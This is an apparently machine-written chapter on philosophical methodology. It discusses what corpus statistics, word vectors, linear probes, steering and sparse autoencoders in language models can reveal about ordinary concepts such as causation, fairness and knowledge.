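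In the Corpus of Contemporary American English, the nouns that most often follow "caused the" are "death" (103 times), "accident" (87), "crash" (80) and "problem" (79). Independent raters classed 30 of the top 50 nouns as negative, 19 as neutral and one as positive. The list was much the same for speech alone, so it doesn't just reflect newspapers' coverage of disasters. Of the 20 most common nouns after "caused the", 16 were negative, compared with seven after "led to the", three after "created the" and one after "produced the". Among eight near-synonyms, only "precipitated the", with 13, did not differ significantly from "caused the". People's tendency to dwell on bad events doesn't fully explain these differences.

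The team also trained word2vec on the corpus without its academic texts, treating "caused the" and "responsible for the" as single words, and did the same with two online encyclopedias of philosophy. The cosine similarities with "caused the" were:

| Texts | "responsible for the" | "blame" | "fault" | "praise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General American English | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| Philosophy encyclopedias | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

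The word "cause" is close to "responsible" in both general English and philosophical texts, but it is close to "blame" only in general English. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that philosophers use "cause" differently from other people. If so, a philosopher's own intuitions are a poor guide to the ordinary concept.

The comparison depends on the method, however. When the team first analysed the encyclopedias with an older technique based on counts, the similarity between "cause" and "responsible" was almost exactly 0, but with word2vec it was 0.41. They distrusted the first figure because limited computer memory had forced them to drop most of the vocabulary. They also checked each set of vectors against people's ratings of how related pairs of words are. The correlation was 0.80 for the general English vectors but only 0.48 for the philosophical ones, so poorer vectors could explain some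 of the apparent difference in usage.

The counts are firmer, but a word can often appear near words for bad things without expressing blame. "Surgeon" probably occurs quite often near "tumour" and "injury", but calling someone a surgeon doesn't criticise them. People may ask about causes mainly when something has gone wrong and they want to prevent it from happening again, which would fit Hitchcock and Knobe's account well enough. The tendency of "cause" to occur with bad outcomes supports the view that causing is close to blaming, but probably not strongly. It is more persuasive alongside the experiments, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Participants in the pen study might have taken "Who caused the problem?" as a question about blame, whereas the writers in the corpus weren't asked that question.

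### Quine's vocabulary

Nobody has an answer key for the ordinary concept of causation, but Oortwijn, Bloem and colleagues (2021) made one for the philosopher W.V.O. Quine's terms in *Challenging Distributional Models with a Conceptual Network of Philosophical Terms*. An expert sorted 74 terms from the index of Quine's *Word and Object* into five groups: language, ontology (what a theory says there is), reality, mind and metalinguistics. Two other Quine specialists checked the groups and agreed with all of them. The researchers then trained several kinds of vectors on nearly everything Quine published in English, about two million words.

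They tested the vectors by checking whether a term was nearer to another term from its own group than to one from a different group. Guessing would be right half the time. The best two methods were right 65 per cent of the time, while word2vec was right 60 per cent of the time when trained on Wikipedia alone and at most 56 per cent when trained on the Quine passages. When they used an algorithm to sort the terms into five groups, the result was close to random, and often most of the terms ended up in one group. They concluded that the vectors were not yet good enough even for exploring a philosopher's work, let alone for testing an interpretation of it.

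Two million words is very little for these methods, and 22 of the terms were in the rarest band, with fewer than 50 occurrences each. Some terms, such as "name" and "form", also have everyday senses that Quine uses alongside the technical ones. Firth had quoted a warning that you cannot guess what "force" means in mechanics from its ordinary meaning. A current language model should be better at telling such senses apart, but it would still have only two million words of Quine to work from.

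Another difficulty, which more text might not fix, is that closeness between vectors mixes several relations that a philosopher has to keep apart. For Quine, singular terms refer to physical objects, so "singular term" and "physical object" are likely to occur together, though the experts put one under language and the other under ontology. Even when Oortwijn and colleagues counted such links as correct, the score for one of the best methods rose only to 73 per cent. Similarly, "fair" could be close to "equal" because fairness is a kind of equality, because it requires equality, or because people keep arguing about whether it does.

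### What people write and what they think

People write about what is notable and leave out what everyone takes for granted, a tendency known as reporting bias. Ulatowski, Weijers and Sytsma describe a version of this in *Corpus Methods in Philosophy*. They checked a philosopher's remark that one often hears of people's "moral responsibility" in everyday speech, and found the phrase only 69 times in the non-academic part of the American corpus, against 9,501 occurrences of "responsibility". Colin Allen replied that speakers drop the word "moral" when the context makes it clear. For example, people who say that a driver should take responsibility for a crash may well mean moral responsibility.

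The bias is probably worse for good conduct than for bad. Jesse Prinz, whom Sytsma and colleagues quote, observes that we blame people for stealing but don't give them medals for not stealing. Written examples of unfairness may likewise outnumber examples of fairness, because people rarely bother to record ordinary fair dealing.

Comparing words within the same texts removes some of this bias. If bad news fully explained which words appear near "caused", similar words should have appeared near "produced". Texts also convey more than they state. Grand and colleagues cite studies of people blind from birth, who know which colours are similar and how "look" differs from "glance", and suggest that patterns of word use may be enough to teach such things. But comparing words can't recover something that writers of all kinds omit if nothing else they write depends on it.

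Opposites can be hard to tell apart by word use because they occur in the same contexts. People discuss fair and unfair decisions in much the same words, so the vectors for "fair" and "unfair" may be close together. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share, which is why Grand and colleagues used both ends of each scale. When they projected words onto one end alone, the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06.

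Subtraction can also pick out the wrong sense of a word. Suppose "unfair" has the counts 6, 6 and 0 in the first invented collection, where "fair" has 6, 6 and 3. The difference is 0, 0 and 3, so the fair–unfair line reflects only the hair count, and "blond" scores higher on it than "just". Adding pairs such as "just" and "unjust" or "equitable" and "inequitable" would dilute this error, because those words have nothing to do with hair. Researchers must know which sense they want before choosing the pairs, so the method relies on some of the intuitions it was supposed to replace.

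What people say can also differ from what they judge. An employee may call a pay offer fair to avoid a quarrel, and an advertiser may call a price fair to sell something. Even sincere speakers can misapply their own concepts. In *English language and philosophy*, Tallant and Andow give the example of a community that calls whales fish. If every use of "fish" were correct, the community could never discover that whales are not fish. Word use therefore doesn't settle what a concept covers, but it is still evidence. Tallant and Andow also argue that if nobody ever used "knowledge" in a way that resembled a philosopher's analysis, that analysis would not be an analysis of knowledge.

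Surveys have the same problem, since they too record what people say, but they let researchers choose the case. Philosophers often need judgements about unusual situations with one detail changed, and Sytsma and colleagues acknowledge that even a large corpus may contain no examples of these. Probably no one would have written about the pens unprompted, both with and without the rule.

### Words and what they refer to

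Even a complete record of what people say might not determine what their words refer to. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) attributes to Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge the view, called externalism, that what words refer to depends on things outside the speaker's mind. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain another liquid, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before either planet has chemistry, people on both say the same things about what they call "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If their writings matched ours word for word, the same training would produce the same vectors on both planets, so the vectors could not show which liquid the word refers to.

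In Putnam's other example, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false. This is partly because ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree experts call a beech. A corpus could therefore mislead in the other direction. Because it includes botanists' writing, the vectors learned from it for "elm" and "beech" may differ more than most speakers' ideas of the two trees do.

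In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use externalism to argue that a language model's words may refer to things the model has never encountered outside text. Some philosophers conclude from this lack of contact that the words don't refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke has never met Peano and has no substantial correct information about him, but he can refer to him because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The text that a model learns from has the same history, so the model's words may get their reference in the same way.

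Whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. Membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. A child has this intention and ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand do not, but it is unclear whether models have it. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, who may have no clear idea of what a speech community is.

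Grindrod gives a more definite answer, arguing that a model can use words meaningfully because it draws on a language that already exists. Philosophers usually ask whether a model satisfies some theory of how thoughts get their content, and Grindrod doubts that it does. Because the question is about words, Grindrod instead applies two theories of how words get their meaning, and argues that both support this answer. One is Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, and the other is Ruth Millikan's theory, which ties a word's meaning to its function. On Evans's account, however, a model can use a name but can't be one of the "producers" on whom the practice of using it depends.

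These replies support the claim that the model's words refer, but they do little to show that we can learn about human concepts from its vectors. Luke refers to Peano even though almost all his beliefs about Peano are false. Similarly, a model's word "fair" could refer to fairness even if its vector for the word mainly recorded stock phrases and descriptions of hair. Premise 1 requires only that use depend partly on how people sort things, not that use fix reference. Most of what people write about water would still be informative about their concept of it if they had never heard of H₂O.

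It is also unclear how far Putnam's examples apply to value words. People let botanists decide which trees are beeches, but few would let a professor of ethics decide whether their wages are fair. If neither experts nor a hidden substance determines what "fair" refers to, the community's usage may do more to determine it. Philosophers who believe that moral facts are independent of opinion will reply that a whole community can be wrong about fairness, as it can about whales, but that is an objection to premise 5, not premise 1.

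## When a direction in a model represents a concept

Suppose researchers train a probe on a model's activations to distinguish deeds that people call fair from those they call unfair, and the probe classifies nine in ten new deeds correctly. They might conclude that the activations contain information about fairness, that the model uses this information, or that the model represents fairness. The probe's accuracy supports the first conclusion much better than the other two. Even that support is incomplete, because accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe found the information in the activations rather than supplying it, as premise 3 requires. Yonatan Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that researchers have drawn several different conclusions from accurate probes, some better justified than others.

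### Presence, use and representation

A language model can contain information that has little or no effect on what it writes. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the components that contributed only to a probe's score made the score collapse but rarely changed the model's text. The text changed every time when the components that contributed only to the output were removed, while the score barely moved.

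In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding draws three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding also proposes a test for each criterion.

A model's activations carry information about a concept if a probe can predict the concept from them in cases it was not fitted to. If half the deeds in a set are fair, a person who knows nothing else about a deed has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is fair. A probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits on new deeds shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about fairness. They may carry more, since a better probe could have a lower loss.

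To test whether a model uses its information about a property, researchers reduce that information, leave the rest of the activation alone, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should give the two words roughly equal probabilities. A switch to "was" would suggest that they had disturbed something else. Similarly, a model that loses its information about fairness should no longer reliably pick the fairer of two ways to divide some money, but it should still be able to add up the shares.

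Misrepresentation is supposed to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activation marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation to mark a noun should correct the classification. This test requires a known correct answer. Questions about grammar usually have one, but for questions about fairness, researchers must first decide whose judgements to use.

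It is hard to edit one property without changing others. Harding suggests checking that probes for other properties still give roughly the same predictions after the edit, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. If two properties are too closely correlated in the training text to separate, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. For example, if the fair shares described in the training text were mostly equal shares, the model might have a direction that is neither clearly about fairness nor clearly about equality.

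*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria make representation relative to a task. The same activations might represent fairness when the model judges a pay dispute but not when it translates a report of one, so the claim that they represent fairness is less general and less useful in explanations. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. The criterion is still useful for a fairness direction. If researchers define the direction as whatever leads the model to say "fair", it can never misrepresent an act, and they can't learn from it whether the model has the right concept.

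### From belief to fairness

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a model has something like a belief, which they take to be an internal mark of whether a sentence is true. They propose four requirements that a model can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. With some adaptation, these also apply to a direction for fairness.

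| Criterion | Proposed by | What a fairness direction would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Harding | Separate fair from unfair deeds that researchers did not use to find it |
| Possible misrepresentation | Harding | Sometimes score a fair deed as unfair, and so cause a wrong answer |
| Accuracy | Herrmann and Levinstein | Agree with people about clear cases, such as a referee who takes a bribe |
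| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | Give "the split was unfair" and "the split was not fair" similar scores |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | Work for wages, trials and games alike |
| Use | Both | Affect the model's judgements of fairness, and little else, when changed |

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a direction represents a concept. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on statements about common facts, but none of those statements were negated, as in "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on some negated sentences did not solve the problem.

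The probes had presumably learned something that coincided with truth in the original statements. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Researchers can't eliminate all of these overlaps, because they have to test probes on statements whose truth is settled. A fairness probe has the same problem, because uncontroversial deeds are fair exactly when people who write online call them fair. A linguist might be content with a probe that detects what these people call fair, but an auditor who wants to know how the model will judge an unfamiliar case needs to know which property the probe detects.

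When the direction for a concept differs between contexts, the difference is harder to interpret for fairness than for truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for negated statements. This counts against a single representation of truth, since truth should be the same thing in both. But if the direction for fair wages differs from the one for fair trials, that may be because people judge the two by somewhat different standards, as pluralists about concepts would expect.

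### What a probe can learn by itself

A flexible enough probe can learn almost anything from activations that preserve the input, including patterns found only in the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

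A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The real task alone would have shown almost no difference between the probes. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten, accuracy on the real task hardly changed, but selectivity rose to 16.6.

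A fairness probe could similarly memorise that "share" goes with fair actions and "cheat" with unfair ones. Researchers can check how easily the probe memorises verbs by training it with a random label for each verb. They can also test it on actions whose verbs never appeared in training.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to random tags. The control task always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so it can be easier than real language in that respect. Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a model's states during step-by-step reasoning will recover an answer. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could succeed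 by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### A moral probe that learned pleasantness

Control tasks detect memorising, but a probe may instead find a real attribute of the deeds other than the one researchers wanted. Suppose all the moral deeds in a training set are pleasant to picture and all the immoral ones are unpleasant. Suppose also that each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. The first is 3 for moral deeds and −3 for immoral ones, and the second is 4 for pleasant deeds and −4 for unpleasant ones.

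The average moral deed in training is at (3, 4) and the average immoral one is at (−3, −4), so subtracting and rescaling as before gives a fitted direction of (0.6, 0.8). The table compares it with directions that track only morality or only pleasantness. A deed that scores above zero counts as moral.

| Deed | Activation | Fitted direction | Morality only | Pleasantness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
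| Moral, pleasant: baking a neighbour a cake | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Immoral, unpleasant: kicking a dog | (−3, −4) | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| Moral, unpleasant: cleaning a stranger's wound | (3, −4) | −1.4 | 3 | −4 |
| Immoral, pleasant: throwing a party with stolen money | (−3, 4) | 1.4 | −3 | 4 |

All three directions sort the cake and the dog correctly, so testing on more deeds of these kinds cannot distinguish them. The wound and the party can, because the fitted direction gets both wrong. Researchers should still test on all four kinds of deed, since a probe that detected only unpleasantness would get the wound and the party right. If they also train on all four in equal numbers, the average moral deed is at (3, 0) and the average immoral one at (−3, 0), so the fitted direction tracks only morality.

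Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found the same problem in real text. One experiment used restaurant reviews in which the writer's opinions of the service and the food matched 90 per cent of the time. Klein trained many probes to detect the opinion of the service, then applied them to reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. In a Qwen model, the rewriting moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service, even among probes that were equally accurate by a statistical test. Another experiment used short biographies of surgeons and nurses. Changing only the person's gender moved the occupation score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between the two jobs.

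More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the unwanted attribute. Probes could also become sensitive to an attribute that is unrelated to the target in ordinary text. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in good and bad reviews, but when Klein chose training reviews in which self-reference went with bad opinions, the probes became sensitive to self-reference. Balancing the training set removed most of the systematic effect, but it worked less well for the restaurants, where the model's directions for food and service overlapped. Researchers who can't balance their training data can at least choose the probe that does best on mismatched examples, which usually reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy.

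The overlap may also be in the model itself. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes could sometimes predict one numerical attribute from representations that mainly encoded another. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions such as pride or fear to descriptions of the same situation. Positive emotions generally made models rate the conduct as more acceptable and negative ones as less acceptable, enough to reverse up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift. A probe that mixes pleasantness with morality could therefore describe the model correctly and still be a poor guide to people. Someone studying human concepts should try to remove the mixture, but an auditor should want to see it because it is part of how the model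 judges.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) concluded that emotional tone does not generally explain models' tendency to conflate different kinds of good. It tested this by pairing pleasant clauses with immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses with moral ones.

### Changing the activation

Steering and ablation test more directly whether the model uses a direction, because they change the activation rather than just the text. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who ablated directions they had found with linear probes. Harding warns that such ablation can remove too little, because a non-linear probe may still find the information. Ablation can also remove too much, as in the invented model, where removing the fitted direction moves the cake from (3, 4) to (0, 0) and deletes its pleasantness along with its morality.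 If the model then stopped recommending the cake, we could not tell which deletion was the cause.

Steering has a further weakness, since a model may respond to steering along a direction it doesn't normally use. Yu and colleagues found that steering along their moral directions reliably changed models' moral outputs, and took this as evidence that models do more than mimic moral language. The result shows that the directions can affect the outputs, but not that each direction affects them as a moral concept would.

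Liga and colleagues show that a direction's effect can depend heavily on the prompt. They added a direction that marks a matter as moral to the activations of 14 models. When the prompt asked what kind of matter something was, each unit of the direction made moral words 6 to 39 percentage points more likely in every model, as expected. When the prompt asked for a judgement without indicating what standard to apply, the direction lowered the model's evaluation of every kind of pair, and not consistently more for the moral ones. It seemed mostly to add a negative tone. A team that had tried only the first prompt might reasonably have concluded that it had found the model's concept of morality.

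### From abstract values to decisions

A probe that works only on text like its training text may have learned that text's style or vocabulary. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes for values transfer from abstract descriptions to particular events and decisions. It used six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

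For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words. According to the main text, GPT-4o wrote these explanations too, but according to the appendix, each tested model wrote its own. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how much it brought the value to mind. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict these scores from the activations, using 90 per cent of the explanations. They kept the layer whose probe did best on the rest, usually a middle layer.

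They applied the probes to three kinds of text: the remaining explanations, descriptions of events, and the models' own reasoning about situations that called for a decision. Some of the descriptions came from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN, and GPT-4o wrote the others. In all three tests and all six models, probes scored texts about their own value higher than texts about other values, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper shows the sizes of these differences in heatmaps and box plots but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The result shows that the probes found something that abstract and concrete texts share, but not how much the probes' performance drops between the two.

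Steering the models along the probes' directions then changed how often they judged an event to be related to a value, and which of two actions they chose. In one example, a Llama model had to pick a restaurant for friends with different diets. Without steering, it chose a popular place and left the vegan and kosher guests to check the menu. Steered towards equality, it chose a restaurant with plenty of options for both. Steering had no visible effect on whether models judged the abstract explanations to be related to a value.

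Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors" in the model, but they also mention a simpler explanation. The models already classified nearly all the abstract texts as clearly related or clearly unrelated, so those classifications had little room to change. For the events and decisions, the researchers had removed the cases that the models classified with the most confidence. The contrast may therefore come from the choice of cases.

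Some of the examples also raise doubts about what the directions represent. In one story, a scientist persists "not by courage" but out of ego. Without steering, the model answered that the story was not related to courage, but with steering it answered that the story was related because it mentions courage as a contrast. This looks more like a direction for the topic of courage than for brave conduct, which is understandable, since the labels recorded how much each word brought courage to mind. In another example, steering a Mistral model towards curiosity led it to approve of an assistant that refused to answer a researcher's question, though a curious person would not be expected to do so. The answer changed from "Unknown" to "Yes", and the template for the decision stories always put the action that expressed the value first, as option A. A general push towards "Yes" or "A" could therefore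 produce some of the same results. Swapping the options and steering with the directions for unrelated values would help rule this out.

The machine-written labels limit what the study can show about people. The probes learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels for what goes with equality, so their success shows that other models contain information that matches those labels. To check the probes, Zhang and colleagues compared their scores on events with ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found high agreement. But models tend to share errors, and no people rated the texts. GPT-4o learned from human writing, so its labels are some evidence about human usage, but they add another step at which information can be lost. In the earlier example, three independent steps were each right nine times in ten. Adding a fourth such step would lower the likelihood ratio from about 3 to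 about 2.4.

Having GPT-4o write the texts causes a separate problem. The sentences about each value had to contain the word for it, so vocabulary could have helped the probes, and the stories may share other patterns in GPT-4o's writing. The events from public sources reduce this worry. The easiest improvement would be to have people label a random sample of both the descriptions and the events. Without those labels, the steering results can only show an auditor how to move a model towards a value as GPT-4o portrays it.

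### Why prediction might recover concepts

Theory also gives us reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that, under certain assumptions, a model that learns to predict the next token develops activations that depend in a simple way on the concepts behind the text.

They suppose that hidden concepts, $c$, produce both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$. The true probability of the next token is then

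$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

A language model computes its own probability from the dot product of two vectors: the final activation for the text, $\mathbf{f}(x)$, and a vector for the token. If the model has learned to predict perfectly, the two probabilities are equal. Taking logarithms and comparing each token with one reference token gives a set of linear equations for $\mathbf{f}(x)$. Their solution is approximately

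$$\mathbf{f}(x) \approx \mathbf{A}\,[\log p(c_1 \mid x),\ \log p(c_2 \mid x),\ \dots] + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on are the possible combinations of concepts, and $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every text. Each number in the activation is a weighted sum of the log probabilities of these combinations, plus a constant. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the difference between their activations lies along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why subtraction, linear probes and steering work as well as they do.

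The concepts are recovered only up to the linear map $\mathbf{A}$, so the theorem doesn't establish which direction represents which concept, and researchers still need labelled examples to find out. It also doesn't guarantee that the map keeps all the concepts distinct, because thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations and an activation has only a few thousand numbers.

Some of the assumptions are more realistic than others. The tokens' vectors must vary enough for the equations to have a solution, and in trained models they almost certainly do. The model must also have had enough data, capacity and training to predict perfectly, which is a common idealisation in this kind of theory.

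It is less plausible that the earlier text affects the next token only through the concepts. After "fair and", the word "square" is likely because the phrase is familiar, whatever the writer thinks about fairness. If we counted the phrase itself as a concept, the hidden concepts would no longer be only those people use to sort and reason about things.

The approximation is also good only if the concepts behind a text can be almost fully determined from the text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer's intentions or tone may not show in the text. For example, "She split the prize equally" doesn't reveal whether the writer thought the split was fair. Further conditions require that, for several thousand tokens, changing the next token hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. Swapping "fair" for "unfair" would violate this requirement, so the proof has to rely on other tokens,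 and it is unclear whether enough of them meet it.

Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the final activation, and only in models trained solely to predict text. The probes in BACH-V worked best in middle layers, and post-training can change what a model has learned.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with artificial data, where probes became more accurate as the observed data revealed more about the hidden concepts. To test it in real models, they used 27 pairs built from word analogies, each differing in one yes-or-no concept. For each pair, they found one direction by subtraction and another with a classifier. The two directions for the same concept lined up closely, much more so than directions for different concepts. This fits the theorem, but the test is not demanding because they derived both directions from the same pairs.

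Liu and colleagues say that even people find it hard to write sentences that differ in only one concept. This may be impossible for fairness, because most philosophers agree that two actions can't differ in fairness unless they also differ in some other way, such as who received what or who had made a promise. Researchers can replace "fair" with "unfair" in a sentence, but that changes only the writer's verdict on the action. To study the actions, they have to vary the other differences across many pairs so that none consistently accompanies fairness, just as they would when studying pleasant and unpleasant actions.

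## Whether features are the parts of a concept

Researchers must choose a concept, such as fairness, before they fit a probe for it, but they interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after it has learned them. If a concept such as justice has parts that nobody has thought of, an SAE might find them.

Training adjusts the dictionary to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a huge number of activations:

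$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots)$$

The reconstruction error, on the left, is the squared distance between the model's activation $\mathbf{h}$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, which is the weighted sum of dictionary items. If training minimised only this error, the SAE could reconstruct each activation from an uninformative mixture of items. The penalty, on the right, grows with the total strength of the active items, which favours using only a few. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The formula assumes that every item has length 1, since otherwise longer items with smaller strengths could give the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Many recent SAEs, called TopK, have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest items for each token.

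This formula doesn't determine how many items the dictionary should have, so researchers have to choose. A larger dictionary can always match a smaller one by leaving the extra items unused, so the best possible score never gets worse with size. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million items. Even the largest had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all.

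Size also affects what kind of items the SAE learns. Suppose a model represents "unfair wages" by adding an "unfair" direction to a "wages" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and does the same for fair and unfair wages, trials and games. Two dictionaries could reconstruct all six combinations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Items | Active for "unfair wages" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
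| Separate | fair, unfair, wages, trials, games | 2 items, each of strength 1 | 2λ |
| Combined | fair wages, unfair wages, fair trials and so on (6 items) | 1 item of strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

An SAE with room for a sixth item can therefore lower its penalty by dropping the general "unfair" item, which is the one a philosopher would want. Grindrod illustrates this problem with coloured shapes and credits it to a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues.

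### Could justice have parts?

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting word2vec's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Perhaps "king" consists of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and the context can change the mixture. Grindrod, who calls this the feature composition view, suggests that in "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday" a model might remove *dangerous* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. If meanings work like this, philosophers could hope to look up the parts of "knowledge" or "justice" in a model instead of guessing them.

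The idea that features are the parts of a concept is only a hypothesis, but it makes predictions. Suppose an SAE decomposed "knows" into features for belief, truth and good reasons. Other SAEs trained on the same model should find the same features. All three should be active when people say that someone knows something, and at least one should be inactive when people deny it. If researchers removed the truth feature, the model should treat "knows" much like "believes with good reason".

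The most interesting tests would be cases like Gettier's. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock, not knowing that it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. They have a true belief and good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that they know the time. A feature that was active in ordinary cases of knowledge and inactive in cases like this one would be a serious candidate for the condition, beyond justified true belief, that philosophers have sought since 1963. However, a single feature labelled "knowledge" could pass the same test, and finding it would not show what the parts of the concept are.

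Jerry Fodor defended a similar theory of word meaning with Jerrold Katz in 1963, but later argued against it. One of his objections is that if meanings had parts, taking one part away should leave another possible meaning. Whatever is red is coloured, so colour seems to be part of the meaning of "red", but it is hard to say what the rest of the meaning could be. If the rest picks out only red things, then it already picks out only coloured things, and the colour part is redundant. Features make the puzzle worse because they come in degrees, and Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the royal feature in "king". Grindrod leaves this unsolved, but thinks that degrees might also help the view, because definitions may have failed only because philosophers assumed that each part must be either present or absent.

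### Meaning without parts

According to holism, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words rather than from a set of parts. "King" would get its meaning from how it relates to "queen", "prince" and the rest of the vocabulary. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models embody this view because they learn a word's vector from its distribution among other words.

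Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meaning unstable. If every word's meaning depends on all the others, learning one new word changes every meaning, and two people with different vocabularies never mean quite the same thing by anything. A holist can reply that people communicate well enough with similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore then asked what makes two meanings similar. Two words may be close together in a space with one set of dimensions and far apart in a space with another, and distances within one space don't tell you how to compare two spaces.

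Grindrod and colleagues answer that only a word's nearest neighbours matter, not its position. You can compare neighbours across two spaces even if the spaces have different dimensions. To see how stable neighbours are, they built count vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. The similarity scores for "know" all changed slightly, but its nine nearest neighbours, starting with "understand", stayed in the same order. "Glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times, moved from near "chandeliers" and "prisms" to near "saucer" and "waiter". Both results seem right, the second because Hemingway's story is set in a café and its glasses are for drinking from.

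Comparing neighbours deals well with the problem about dimensions, but having the same neighbours may not amount to having the same meaning. Opposites such as "fair" and "unfair" may share most of their neighbours. Two people could both place "fair" near "just", "equal" and "deserve" and still disagree about whether hourly pay is fair. Comparing neighbours also requires finding the same word or feature in both spaces. Researchers can easily match words by spelling, but they have to match SAE features by their directions or by the labels they give them.

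### Are features building blocks?

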